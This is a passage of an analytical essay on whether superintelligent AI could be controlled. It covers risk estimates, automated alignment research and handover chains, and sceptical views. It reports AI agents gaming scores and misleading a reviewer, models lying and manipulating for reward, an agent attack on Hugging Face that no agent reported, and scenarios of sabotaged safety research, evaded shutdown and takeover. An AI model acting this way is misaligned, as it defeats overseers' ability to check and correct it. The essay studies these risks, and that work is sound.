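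One reply uses examples from human history instead of comparisons between species. *Precedents for the unprecedented* offers cases such as the Normans, in which a better-organised group arrives and rebuilds the place to suit itself, and the people already there cannot undo it. These cases show that a much smaller gap than the one between ferns and people can be enough for this to happen. But the objection still applies, because the English hadn't built the Normans either.

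A second reply, from Aguirre, appeals to the law of requisite variety, formulated by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby in the 1950s. Under this law, roughly, a controller needs as many possible responses as the thing it controls has ways of causing trouble. If a system can cause 1,000 kinds of trouble and its overseer has 10 responses, the overseer can at best reduce the possible outcomes to 100. But this calculation holds only if a given response never turns two kinds of trouble into the same outcome. A working off switch breaks that condition, since every kind of trouble then ends with the system off. The law therefore gives no reason to think that shutdown must fail. Shutdown depends on whether the switch still works once the system has a reason to disable it, which the law doesn't address.

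*Superintelligence cannot be contained* uses the theory of computation to argue that no checker can always tell whether a program would harm people. If one could, it could also tell whether any program will ever finish. We would add a harmful step to the end of the program and check the new version, which does harm only if the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether every program will finish. The proof is sound, but it covers simple programs as well as superintelligent ones, so it can't explain why the danger would change above human level. Engineers also don't need a method that works on every program, because they can refuse to run the ones they can't check.

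Yampolskiy (2022) points out in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody has formally established that people could control such systems, an argument that relies on none of these comparisons. This seems the strongest reply, because a company that proposes to build something so powerful should have to show that it can control it. Still, the missing proof supports caution without proving danger, so it falls short of Aguirre's claim that "we absolutely will not control" superintelligence. Aguirre partly concedes this, saying that his conclusion "approaches" a mathematical fact because the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

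Even an uncontrolled system might not set out to subjugate people. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to describe other ways that powerful agents come to coexist. These outcomes are more reassuring about human-level AI than about superintelligence, because they require both sides to be powerful. If one side could get everything it wants without the other, it would have much less reason to compromise.

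### Why loss of control would come before misuse

Amodei's list of dangers includes terrorists, power-hungry governments, and AI systems that act on their own aims. With a superintelligence, the first two dangers seem to depend on whether people can control the system. A terrorist would have to be able to make it design a weapon, and a ruler who wanted to use it to stay in power forever would have to keep it loyal. If nobody can direct the system, neither plan works, and the ruler loses power along with everyone else. Aguirre notes that if humanity lost control, the US government would lose control of the United States and the Communist Party would lose control of China.

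*Misalignment or misuse?*, a 2025 paper, presents a dilemma in which a misaligned system might take over, while an aligned one would give the people in charge of it an unparalleled concentration of power. It argues that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much. The control problem therefore arises first, but it isn't necessarily the worst problem, because solving it would make a permanent dictatorship possible.

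The step works well if control is all or nothing, but less well if control can be partial or temporary. A ruler who could direct a superintelligence for only a year might abolish elections before losing control of it. Some misuse requires hardly any control, since someone who wanted mass destruction might only need a system to follow their first instruction. Even a system that nobody could control might lead to war, because a government might attack a rival that it believed was about to control a superintelligence.

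Gradual loss of control causes similar trouble. *Human Control* (2023), which gives mathematical definitions of control, shows that a system can obey every instruction to shut down and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If turning it off would do serious harm, even a vigilant person has no reason to give the instruction. An official might come to depend on such a system while still being able to use it against opponents. Misuse and loss of control would then occur together and could make each other worse, because a group trying to seize power would have good reasons to give its AI more authority and fewer checks. Putting loss of control first therefore makes most sense for a superintelligence that escapes abruptly, since people would have to deal with both problems at once if control were lost more slowly.

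### Risk estimates from 2026

Well-known researchers gave estimates in 2026 that people often quote together, although the estimates describe different events. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports the estimate that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave in September. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, described a figure of that size as not unreasonable, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Hinton's own earlier estimate appears in La Nouvelle Tribune (2026).

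Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method companies use to train chatbots from human feedback. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports the numerical estimates he gave for that risk the same month. He discussed the risk again in November in the Hinton Lectures, which 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces.

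| Who and when | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% within thirty years |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | more than 10% within the next decade |
| Hinton, 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 10% within a decade is not an unreasonable estimate |
| Christiano, September 2026 | catastrophic loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
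| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | "high risk" within three years |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if the world builds AI as fast and as easily as it can | "something like a coin flip" |

Christiano counts an event as a takeover only if anyone who tried to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Humanity could survive such a takeover, so his figures are not estimates of extinction risk. He hopes the real probability is much lower than 50%, because he doesn't expect the world to take the fastest route, but he thinks the risk remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

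The 15% and 50% figures, given two months apart, therefore do not show that his estimate rose. He did become more worried about one part of the argument. According to Infobae, he had raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds by November, based on data in which he had little confidence. TheZvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, relays another figure from that month, a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development. That figure does not address whether such a system would try to do so.

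All these numbers are personal judgements. Christiano told his audience that he had no quantitative model and no similar past events to count, and that "any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion". Other experts disagree with the conclusion altogether. According to Antena 3, the AI researcher Gary Marcus expects AI to worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible scenario in which it wipes out humanity soon.

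The estimates also don't all support the mechanism that Bostrom and Aguirre describe. Christiano's explanation of why AI might turn on people starts with ordinary training, which rewards models for high scores. Models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get those scores, and punishing them sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Superhuman ability enters his explanation later, as the reason a takeover attempt might succeed. In his September statement, which TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) quotes, he expects people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment than they have now, but he doesn't claim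 that control is impossible.

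## The view that human-level systems can help control their successors

AI systems may be able to help people work out how to align a superintelligence. Before anyone builds one, people will probably have very large numbers of AI systems that match good safety researchers and whose work they can still check. Those systems could do the research needed to make a slightly more capable generation safe, and each generation could do the same for the next. On this view, the human-level stage is an opportunity, because the millions of copies that worried Karnofsky could do safety research.

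The main attraction of this approach is that people who could never check a superintelligence themselves might only have to check a system slightly more capable than they are, with help from thousands of AI assistants they have already tested. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. If an AI doing this research claims that a training method makes models lie less, people can train a model that way and count the lies. Carlsmith is less optimistic about questions that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle, where research looks more like philosophy or futurism.

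The view also assumes that useful helpers arrive before dangerous systems. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that a million fast-thinking AI systems as ruthless as Stalin would be better at seizing control than at alignment research. Carlsmith accepts this possibility but expects that systems able to cause a loss of control could usually do top-level safety research too. The attack on Hugging Face makes the worry more plausible, since it required hacking skill but no ability to do safety research.

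### The developers' plan

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and now holds that post at Resolution, a non-profit that studies alignment. In June 2026, he told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some version of the same plan:

- character training, which tries to make models behave well in general instead of only following specific rules;
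- scalable oversight, in which models help supervise themselves and each other, so that supervision keeps pace as they get stronger;
- monitoring, in which developers watch the models closely for bad behaviour and correct what they find.

Scalable oversight relies partly on character training, because a model with bad aims would make a poor supervisor. Monitoring then has to catch any problems those two fail to prevent. Irving thinks combining all three could work, though he knows of no strong argument that it will.

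### How handover would work

At some point, people would rely on AI systems both to do and to judge the work of making later systems safe. This is called handover. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out a plan of this kind in order to criticise it. Irving is one of the co-authors. The plan repeats a cycle:

1. People build an agent that can do safety experiments and check that it isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
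2. Many copies of the agent work with human researchers on ways to align its successor.
3. Together they produce a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor isn't scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the generation after it.

In the first few cycles, people make most of the important judgements. They choose what to study, decide whether a laboratory result would hold elsewhere, and put the evidence together. The agents write code, run experiments and look for misbehaviour, and anyone who doubts a result can repeat the experiment.

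Later, the agents propose their own lines of research and write more of the safety assessments, using concepts that people may not recognise. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role to that of a funding body, which reads its grant holders' work and decides what to fund next. If people eventually can't understand the agents' reports at all, they are no longer verifying anything directly.

Developers have some choice about when to hand research over to AI. Carlsmith points out that they don't have to do it as soon as AI matches the best human researchers. People could review the work as it comes in and step in only when they find a problem, which wouldn't necessarily slow the research down. They would need to hand over fully only when their reviews no longer improved the work.

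Trust can pass along the chain only if each agent has good aims, can work out how to align the next agent, and is not overconfident in its safety assessments. One confident mistake by a loyal agent could break the chain as thoroughly as disloyalty would. Bowkis and colleagues add that each assessment must cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's own research, because the next assessment will depend on that research.

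### A chain of ten handovers

Suppose that each handover preserves the intended aims with probability 0.95, that failures are independent, and that nobody repairs them. The probability that ten handovers in a row succeed is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so at least one would fail about 40% of the time. The result changes a great deal if people can notice and repair a failure before the next handover, or if the failures have a common cause.

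| Assumption | Unrepaired failures per handover | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, no repair | 5% | 60% |
| People catch and repair half of the failures | 2.5% | 78% |
| People catch and repair four-fifths of them | 1% | 90% |
| As above, but half of all failures come from a flaw the checks share and always miss | 3% | 74% |
| No repair, but all ten handovers succeed or fail together | 5%, all at once | 95% |

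Correlation can make the chain more likely to hold. If a single property of the training method decides all ten outcomes, the chain faces one risk instead of ten. But correlation also makes repair much less effective when the same flaw affects both the systems and the checks on them. This is a serious concern when copies of one model review research done by other copies.

Smaller steps don't automatically help. Twenty handovers that each have a 97.5% chance of success will all succeed about as often as ten that each have a 95% chance. Halving the size of each step doubles the number of steps, so it improves the odds only if it cuts the risk per step by more than half.

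Nobody knows how likely even one handover is to go well, and correlated evidence could make the odds look much better than they are. Suppose three tests each miss a scheming model one time in ten. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if they fail for unrelated reasons, but one time in ten if they share the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues worry that developers could treat correlated evidence as independent even when every individual experiment is correct.

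### Automated safety research in 2026

Two studies from 2026, both involving Anthropic, tested whether AI can do any of this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a small version of the problem of supervising something smarter than oneself. The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a much weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. For example, if the teacher got 60% of questions right and training on the correct answers would have brought the strong model to 80%, a result of 70% would score 0.5.

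Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum. They did much better when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, because otherwise they all soon tried similar things.

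The score of 0.97 overstates how useful the agents' methods were. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could adapt their methods to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 when the researchers applied it to mathematics but only 0.47 on computer code. The second-best method made results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

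The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. Others worked out correct answers by changing one submission at a time and watching the score. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Anthropic concluded that the main difficulty may shift from having ideas to evaluating them, and that the results did not mean that current models were "general-purpose alignment scientists".

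*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) moved closer to practical safety work. It covered ten known failures, including deception, power seeking, obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document, and telling users what they want to hear. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model so that it misbehaved less. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could not have the small model imitate a stronger one. A separate program scored the results and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

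The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it. A method also got zero overall unless it improved the result on every test it was scored on, which is harsh on someone with only one try.

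The difference in cost may matter more than whether the agents or the researchers did better. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150. Starting agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that people decide how to measure a failure, agents search for promising fixes, and people then refine what the agents find.

One experiment in the August study resembled a single step in the chain. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model scored 65% in an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5's best attempt used only about 2,400 examples.

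This is encouraging for the stepwise view, since a weaker model did much of the work of aligning a stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve scores on the same audit that produced the 65%. The audit also covered only failures that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

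### Whether a misaligned helper could corrupt the research

A misaligned agent might sabotage the research people ask it to do. It could design a test its successor would pass, leave out a worrying result, or put a flaw into the training method. Each later generation might then inherit the damage.

Defenders can answer that sabotage by a human-level agent would be hard to keep up. People can choose the tests, keep some of them secret, repeat important experiments and use a different model to look for mistakes. The agent would have to get past all these checks repeatedly, and the developer could stop trusting it if it were caught even once. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to invent the methods themselves. In the August study, agents had to describe each method before seeing its results, and the operating system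 blocked their access to the final test.

Those checks worked reasonably well. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. In most cases, an agent reran the same method to get a higher score by luck, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. The reviewer and the model that confirmed the cheating were both copies of Claude Opus 4.8, like the agents, so the true number could be higher if the copies overlook the same things. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

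Bowkis and colleagues think the chain could fail even if no agent commits sabotage. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining mistakes may also be unlike any that people make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. If a safety assessment is wrong, the developer may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake, whereas other sciences can recover from mistakes by trying again.

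Part of the difficulty is that people can confirm a problem more easily than its absence. As another commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out, a person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that something specific is missing from a paper, but has nothing specific to check if the reviewer says nothing is missing. Anthropic hopes that agents will discover better ways to train strong models from weak supervision, which developers could then use to train agents for work that is harder to judge. That would extend the chain beyond what people can measure today, but only if the methods carry over to the harder work.

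So the defenders' reply is convincing for research with a measurable result, where the 2026 studies support it. It is much weaker for the judgement that matters most at each handover, which is whether the evidence as a whole justifies trusting the next system.

### Why this view makes time valuable

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that if human-level systems can do useful safety research, extra time while people can still check them is far more useful than it was a few years ago. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can misbehave in revealing ways, and he believes that "an extra year or two" before they reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

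Amodei called for this now for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to employees', that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he suggested using the time to improve operations, do alignment research, study what happens inside models, and test more.

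Irving told Reed that a pause of a few months could also let developers move staff and computers to safety work and use safer training methods that are two to ten times slower. Chen and colleagues give another reason to want more time. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took half an hour of training, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works for days. Safety research could then fall behind capabilities research, which usually gets results sooner.

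People need time for their own decisions too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a hypothetical past century with the same technological change but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It argues that people can't leave every hard decision to a future aligned superintelligence, because some will come up before one exists. One such decision is whether to trust the next generation of AI.

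Other developers quickly supported Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators as well, Elon Musk backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

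*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors without human involvement. One way to impose it is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. People would then have at least that long to examine each model before it starts work on its successor.

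Critics replied that the time available is far too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up the safety research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while their government seeks an international agreement. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Companies could keep using their previous model during the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which the group expects to add about two weeks of delay if it remains in place throughout the transition.

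Amodei still opposes a complete stop, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. TheZvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains why he believes people can do this, or why he expects Anthropic would find out if he were wrong.

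## The view that greater intelligence need not bring control over the world

Controlling a superintelligence matters less if it could not take over anyway. Sceptics of AI takeover accept that AI may come to outperform people at most intellectual work, but they doubt that this would let it run the world. Power also depends on money, allies, legal authority and time, and people have most of these today. People can also use AI themselves, so they would not face a hostile system unaided.

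### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the fullest statement of this view. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human direction.

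Narayanan and Kapoor want to ask about power instead of intelligence, and they define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool. They therefore think the relevant comparison is between AI and people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent.

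In chess, a human partner adds almost nothing to a top program, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to be like that. Where superhuman speed is essential, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people control the rest. In many other areas, the main limit is chance. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Newer experiments have cast some doubt on the prediction about persuasion.

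In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, AI could lead to loss of control in two steps. More capable systems would gain more power, and powerful systems would then act against people. Those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on preventing the first. For example, a company might let an AI prepare payments but not release them, or install a circuit breaker that halts automated trading when prices move too far.

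They also expect institutions to have time to set up such limits, because new technology is adopted slowly. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had redesigned whole factories around production lines. Hospitals have good reason to be just as slow. The software company Epic sold them a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it partly relied on doctors having already suspected the condition.

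Slow adoption would also screen out badly behaved systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tries to steal them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. This would catch systems that misbehave early, but people who fear a treacherous turn are worried about a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. They may be right, but they are assuming that detection will improve at least as fast as deception.

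The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning about speed. It accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption by institutions also restrains only those who need an institution's permission. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without the company having adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this for human criminals in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they write that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for safety therefore depends more on good defences than on slow adoption.

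### Resilience instead of a single point of control

Narayanan and Kapoor want those defences spread across society. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely on email filters, secure browsers and staff training. They would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment to guard against biological weapons. They call the general approach resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can fully predict.

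They reject the alternative, nonproliferation, which would limit powerful AI to a few organisations that governments can watch. They think it would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and one leaked model could defeat it. It would also leave many businesses dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them, much as worms exploited flaws shared by many Microsoft Windows computers in the 2000s.

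Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two approaches conflict. Releasing powerful models openly gives defenders access to them, but it could also let a superintelligence escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course, but a developer can't withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Resilience also requires people to survive the first failure with enough power to respond, and a successful takeover would by definition leave them without that power.

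The writer Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow economic change but not their optimism about safety. He argued that AI gains dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, so governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. In their 2026 reply, Narayanan and Kapoor said that governments should first get better at ordinary policymaking. They added that if governments don't invest in resilience, events may force them to impose harsher restrictions that work less well.

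### Whether better planning would pay off

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will calculate far better than people, and ask where this would help. They distinguish short-term work, such as designing a bridge, from long-term strategy, such as leading a country. An engineer can check a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can be confident that a national strategy works until the country has tried it.

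Barak and Edelman then imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second firm would have a large advantage, because both would have excellent engineers and neither could predict far into the future. Sophisticated weather models do much better than simple rules a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. The same may be true of wars and markets, because they depend on many people reacting to each other.

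Suppose a takeover plan has twenty steps that must all work, each with an independent 90% chance of success. The plan would succeed only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so even a brilliant planner would do badly if it relied on such a long chain. But real planners can respond to failure. If the system can make a second, independent attempt at any failed step, each step works 99% of the time and the plan succeeds about 82% of the time. Unpredictability therefore protects people much better when a failed step exposes the plan or uses up something the system can't replace.

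Barak and Edelman also use data on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above it, although they earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above average. This is reasonable evidence that cleverness matters less for running a company than for medicine. We can infer little from it about a system far outside the human range, which might do things no chief executive has been able to do, such as read every document in the company.

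A takeover might not need superior long-range strategy either. A reader commented under Barak and Edelman's essay that AI has to find only one kind of strategy in which it has a large advantage. They themselves expect AI to surpass people at hacking, which can succeed within hours, but they answer that people could use short-term AI to build computer systems with mathematically proven security. The dispute is then over whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

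Their last argument is about where long-term goals would come from. An AI programmer that is rewarded separately for each task has no reason to do badly on one task in order to do better on later ones. They wrote this about systems like GPT-3, and it doesn't fit the July attack well, because some agents helped others even though doing so probably lowered their own scores. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate, which may partly explain this.

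Even sceptics may not agree that people will keep making the strategic decisions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says Narayanan seems to expect human chief executives to leave most big decisions to AI, and objects that this is hard to call normal.

### Many minds under common laws

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in *Science* in March 2026 that advanced intelligence will be plural and social rather than a single mind. Human history gives this some support. Barak and Edelman note that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more people's work, not because he was smarter. If AI develops the same way, the greatest abilities would belong to networks of people and machines, and no single system could easily seize them.

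But a plural superintelligence could still be dangerous. Bostrom's collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and Karnofsky's takeover scenario involves millions of them. A growing city displaces the animals that lived there, even though no single mind is in charge of it. Human control depends on whether people remain necessary members of the network, which plurality alone doesn't guarantee.

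The economist Robin Hanson offers a reason why people might be safe even if machines didn't need them. He has long argued that people should care more about whether advanced machines obey the law than about whether they share human values. He compares humanity to a retiree choosing a country to live in, who has few skills to offer and mainly wants the inhabitants to respect a foreigner's savings. Many competing machines would need property and contracts to deal with each other. If they used one set of laws for everyone, robbing humans would weaken the rules that protect the machines from each other.

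People who fear takeover can reply that law has often protected one group and not another. European settlers enforced contracts among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. AI systems could treat humans the same way, since they could easily tell a human owner from a machine. Hanson's argument is strongest while the systems distrust each other and each expects that it could be the next to lose its property. The argument also requires courts and police that will protect people, which would be less certain if AI did most court and police work.

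### The analogy with firms and states

Companies and governments can already do things that no individual can do or fully understand, yet people manage to govern them to some extent. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants, whose owners competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. More recently, the self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. Social media has been harder to regulate, partly because social harms are difficult to trace to a particular product.

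These successes relied on features of human organisations that a superintelligence might lack.

| What makes firms and states governable | Would a superintelligence have it? |
|---|---|
| Their members can refuse orders, resign or report wrongdoing | Probably not, if copies of one system do all the work |
| They need outside workers, customers and suppliers | At first, but less once AI can run factories and power stations |
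| Courts can seize their money and imprison their leaders | Only if people could still enforce a judgment against it |
| They take weeks or months over large decisions | No, it could act much faster than a regulator |
| Outsiders can learn how they work, often by hiring former employees | Doubtful, for work beyond human ability |
| Rivals of similar strength limit what they can do | Only if such rivals exist and do not collude with it |

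The first feature may matter most. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers and officials to carry out the order, and many coups have failed because such people refused. AI agents could replace them, and the July agents are a discouraging sign, since none reported the attack to a human.

Human organisations have also escaped control with all of these features in place. The East India Company conquered much of India with a private army before the British government took over. No higher authority can reliably stop the most powerful states from going to war.

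Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this well by arguing that the missing features depend on how people use AI. They would add AI agents to existing organisations and oppose large "AI organizations" that a developer runs alongside traditional ones. A company that kept human staff in its finance, legal and security departments would still have people who could refuse an order. The analogy is therefore most reassuring about human-level AI working inside ordinary institutions, and much less reassuring about a superintelligence that no longer needs those institutions.

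### Whether a misaligned system would choose conquest

Even a system with the wrong goals might prefer to leave people alone. The argument for this, from evolutionary biology and game theory, starts from the fact that creatures with conflicting interests often live side by side. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because both benefit, as the wolves keep other predators away and catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. People mostly avoid jellyfish, and they ignore plankton altogether.

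According to this argument, greater ability makes every option easier, so it doesn't make conquest more likely. A system that could defeat humanity could also trade with it, or find an energy source that people don't use. Fighting also tends to get harder as it goes on, since desperate people find ways to hit back.

As with the timing of a treacherous turn, the choice between attacking and keeping the peace depends on the system's chance of winning and how much it values peace. If sharing resources with people is worth 95% as much to it as controlling all the resources, and defeat is worth nothing, it should attack only when its chance of winning exceeds 95%. Human-level copies might rarely be that sure of winning, but a superintelligence with a 99% chance would still expect to gain by attacking.

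Unlike jellyfish, people could also build a rival. A superintelligence might tolerate humanity's use of land and electricity but still want to stop people from making another superintelligence with different goals. Its indifference would not protect humanity either, just as people have destroyed many rainforest species without hostility because they wanted the land.

### What the sceptics still fear

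Barak and Edelman expect people to use AI for war, repression and manipulation, and note that Joseph Stalin once controlled nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. They accept that a failure at one dominant company could be catastrophic, for instance if its AI agent controlled almost every consumer device. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although a military might give AI the means to use force before the rest of society adopts the technology.

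They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of these risks, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero, but they do not dismiss it. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan called existential threats one of several "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were studying them.

Narayanan has also become more specific about what could prove him wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference speech from July, he said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself without people. In September, he responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now leads. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because somebody has to do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and he thinks this helps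 them stay in control. A fully closed loop, in which AI builds its own successors, could remove that safeguard. He doubts that it would produce a superintelligence, since the outside world would still impose limits, but he considers it a better target for regulation than the computing power used in training. Amodei expects such a loop to have much larger effects and wants to limit its speed.

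## The view that people would give up control before any takeover

Narayanan expects people to stay in control partly because AI research still needs them for the work between tasks. That protection lasts only while companies keep people in those roles, and companies have strong reasons not to. Other writers therefore expect people to hand over control themselves, one job or decision at a time, because AI does the work faster or better. This passive form of loss of control could happen even with AI that is no smarter than people and has no goal of harming them.

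### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also can't run without people's work, taxes and cooperation, which gives people a second kind of influence. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

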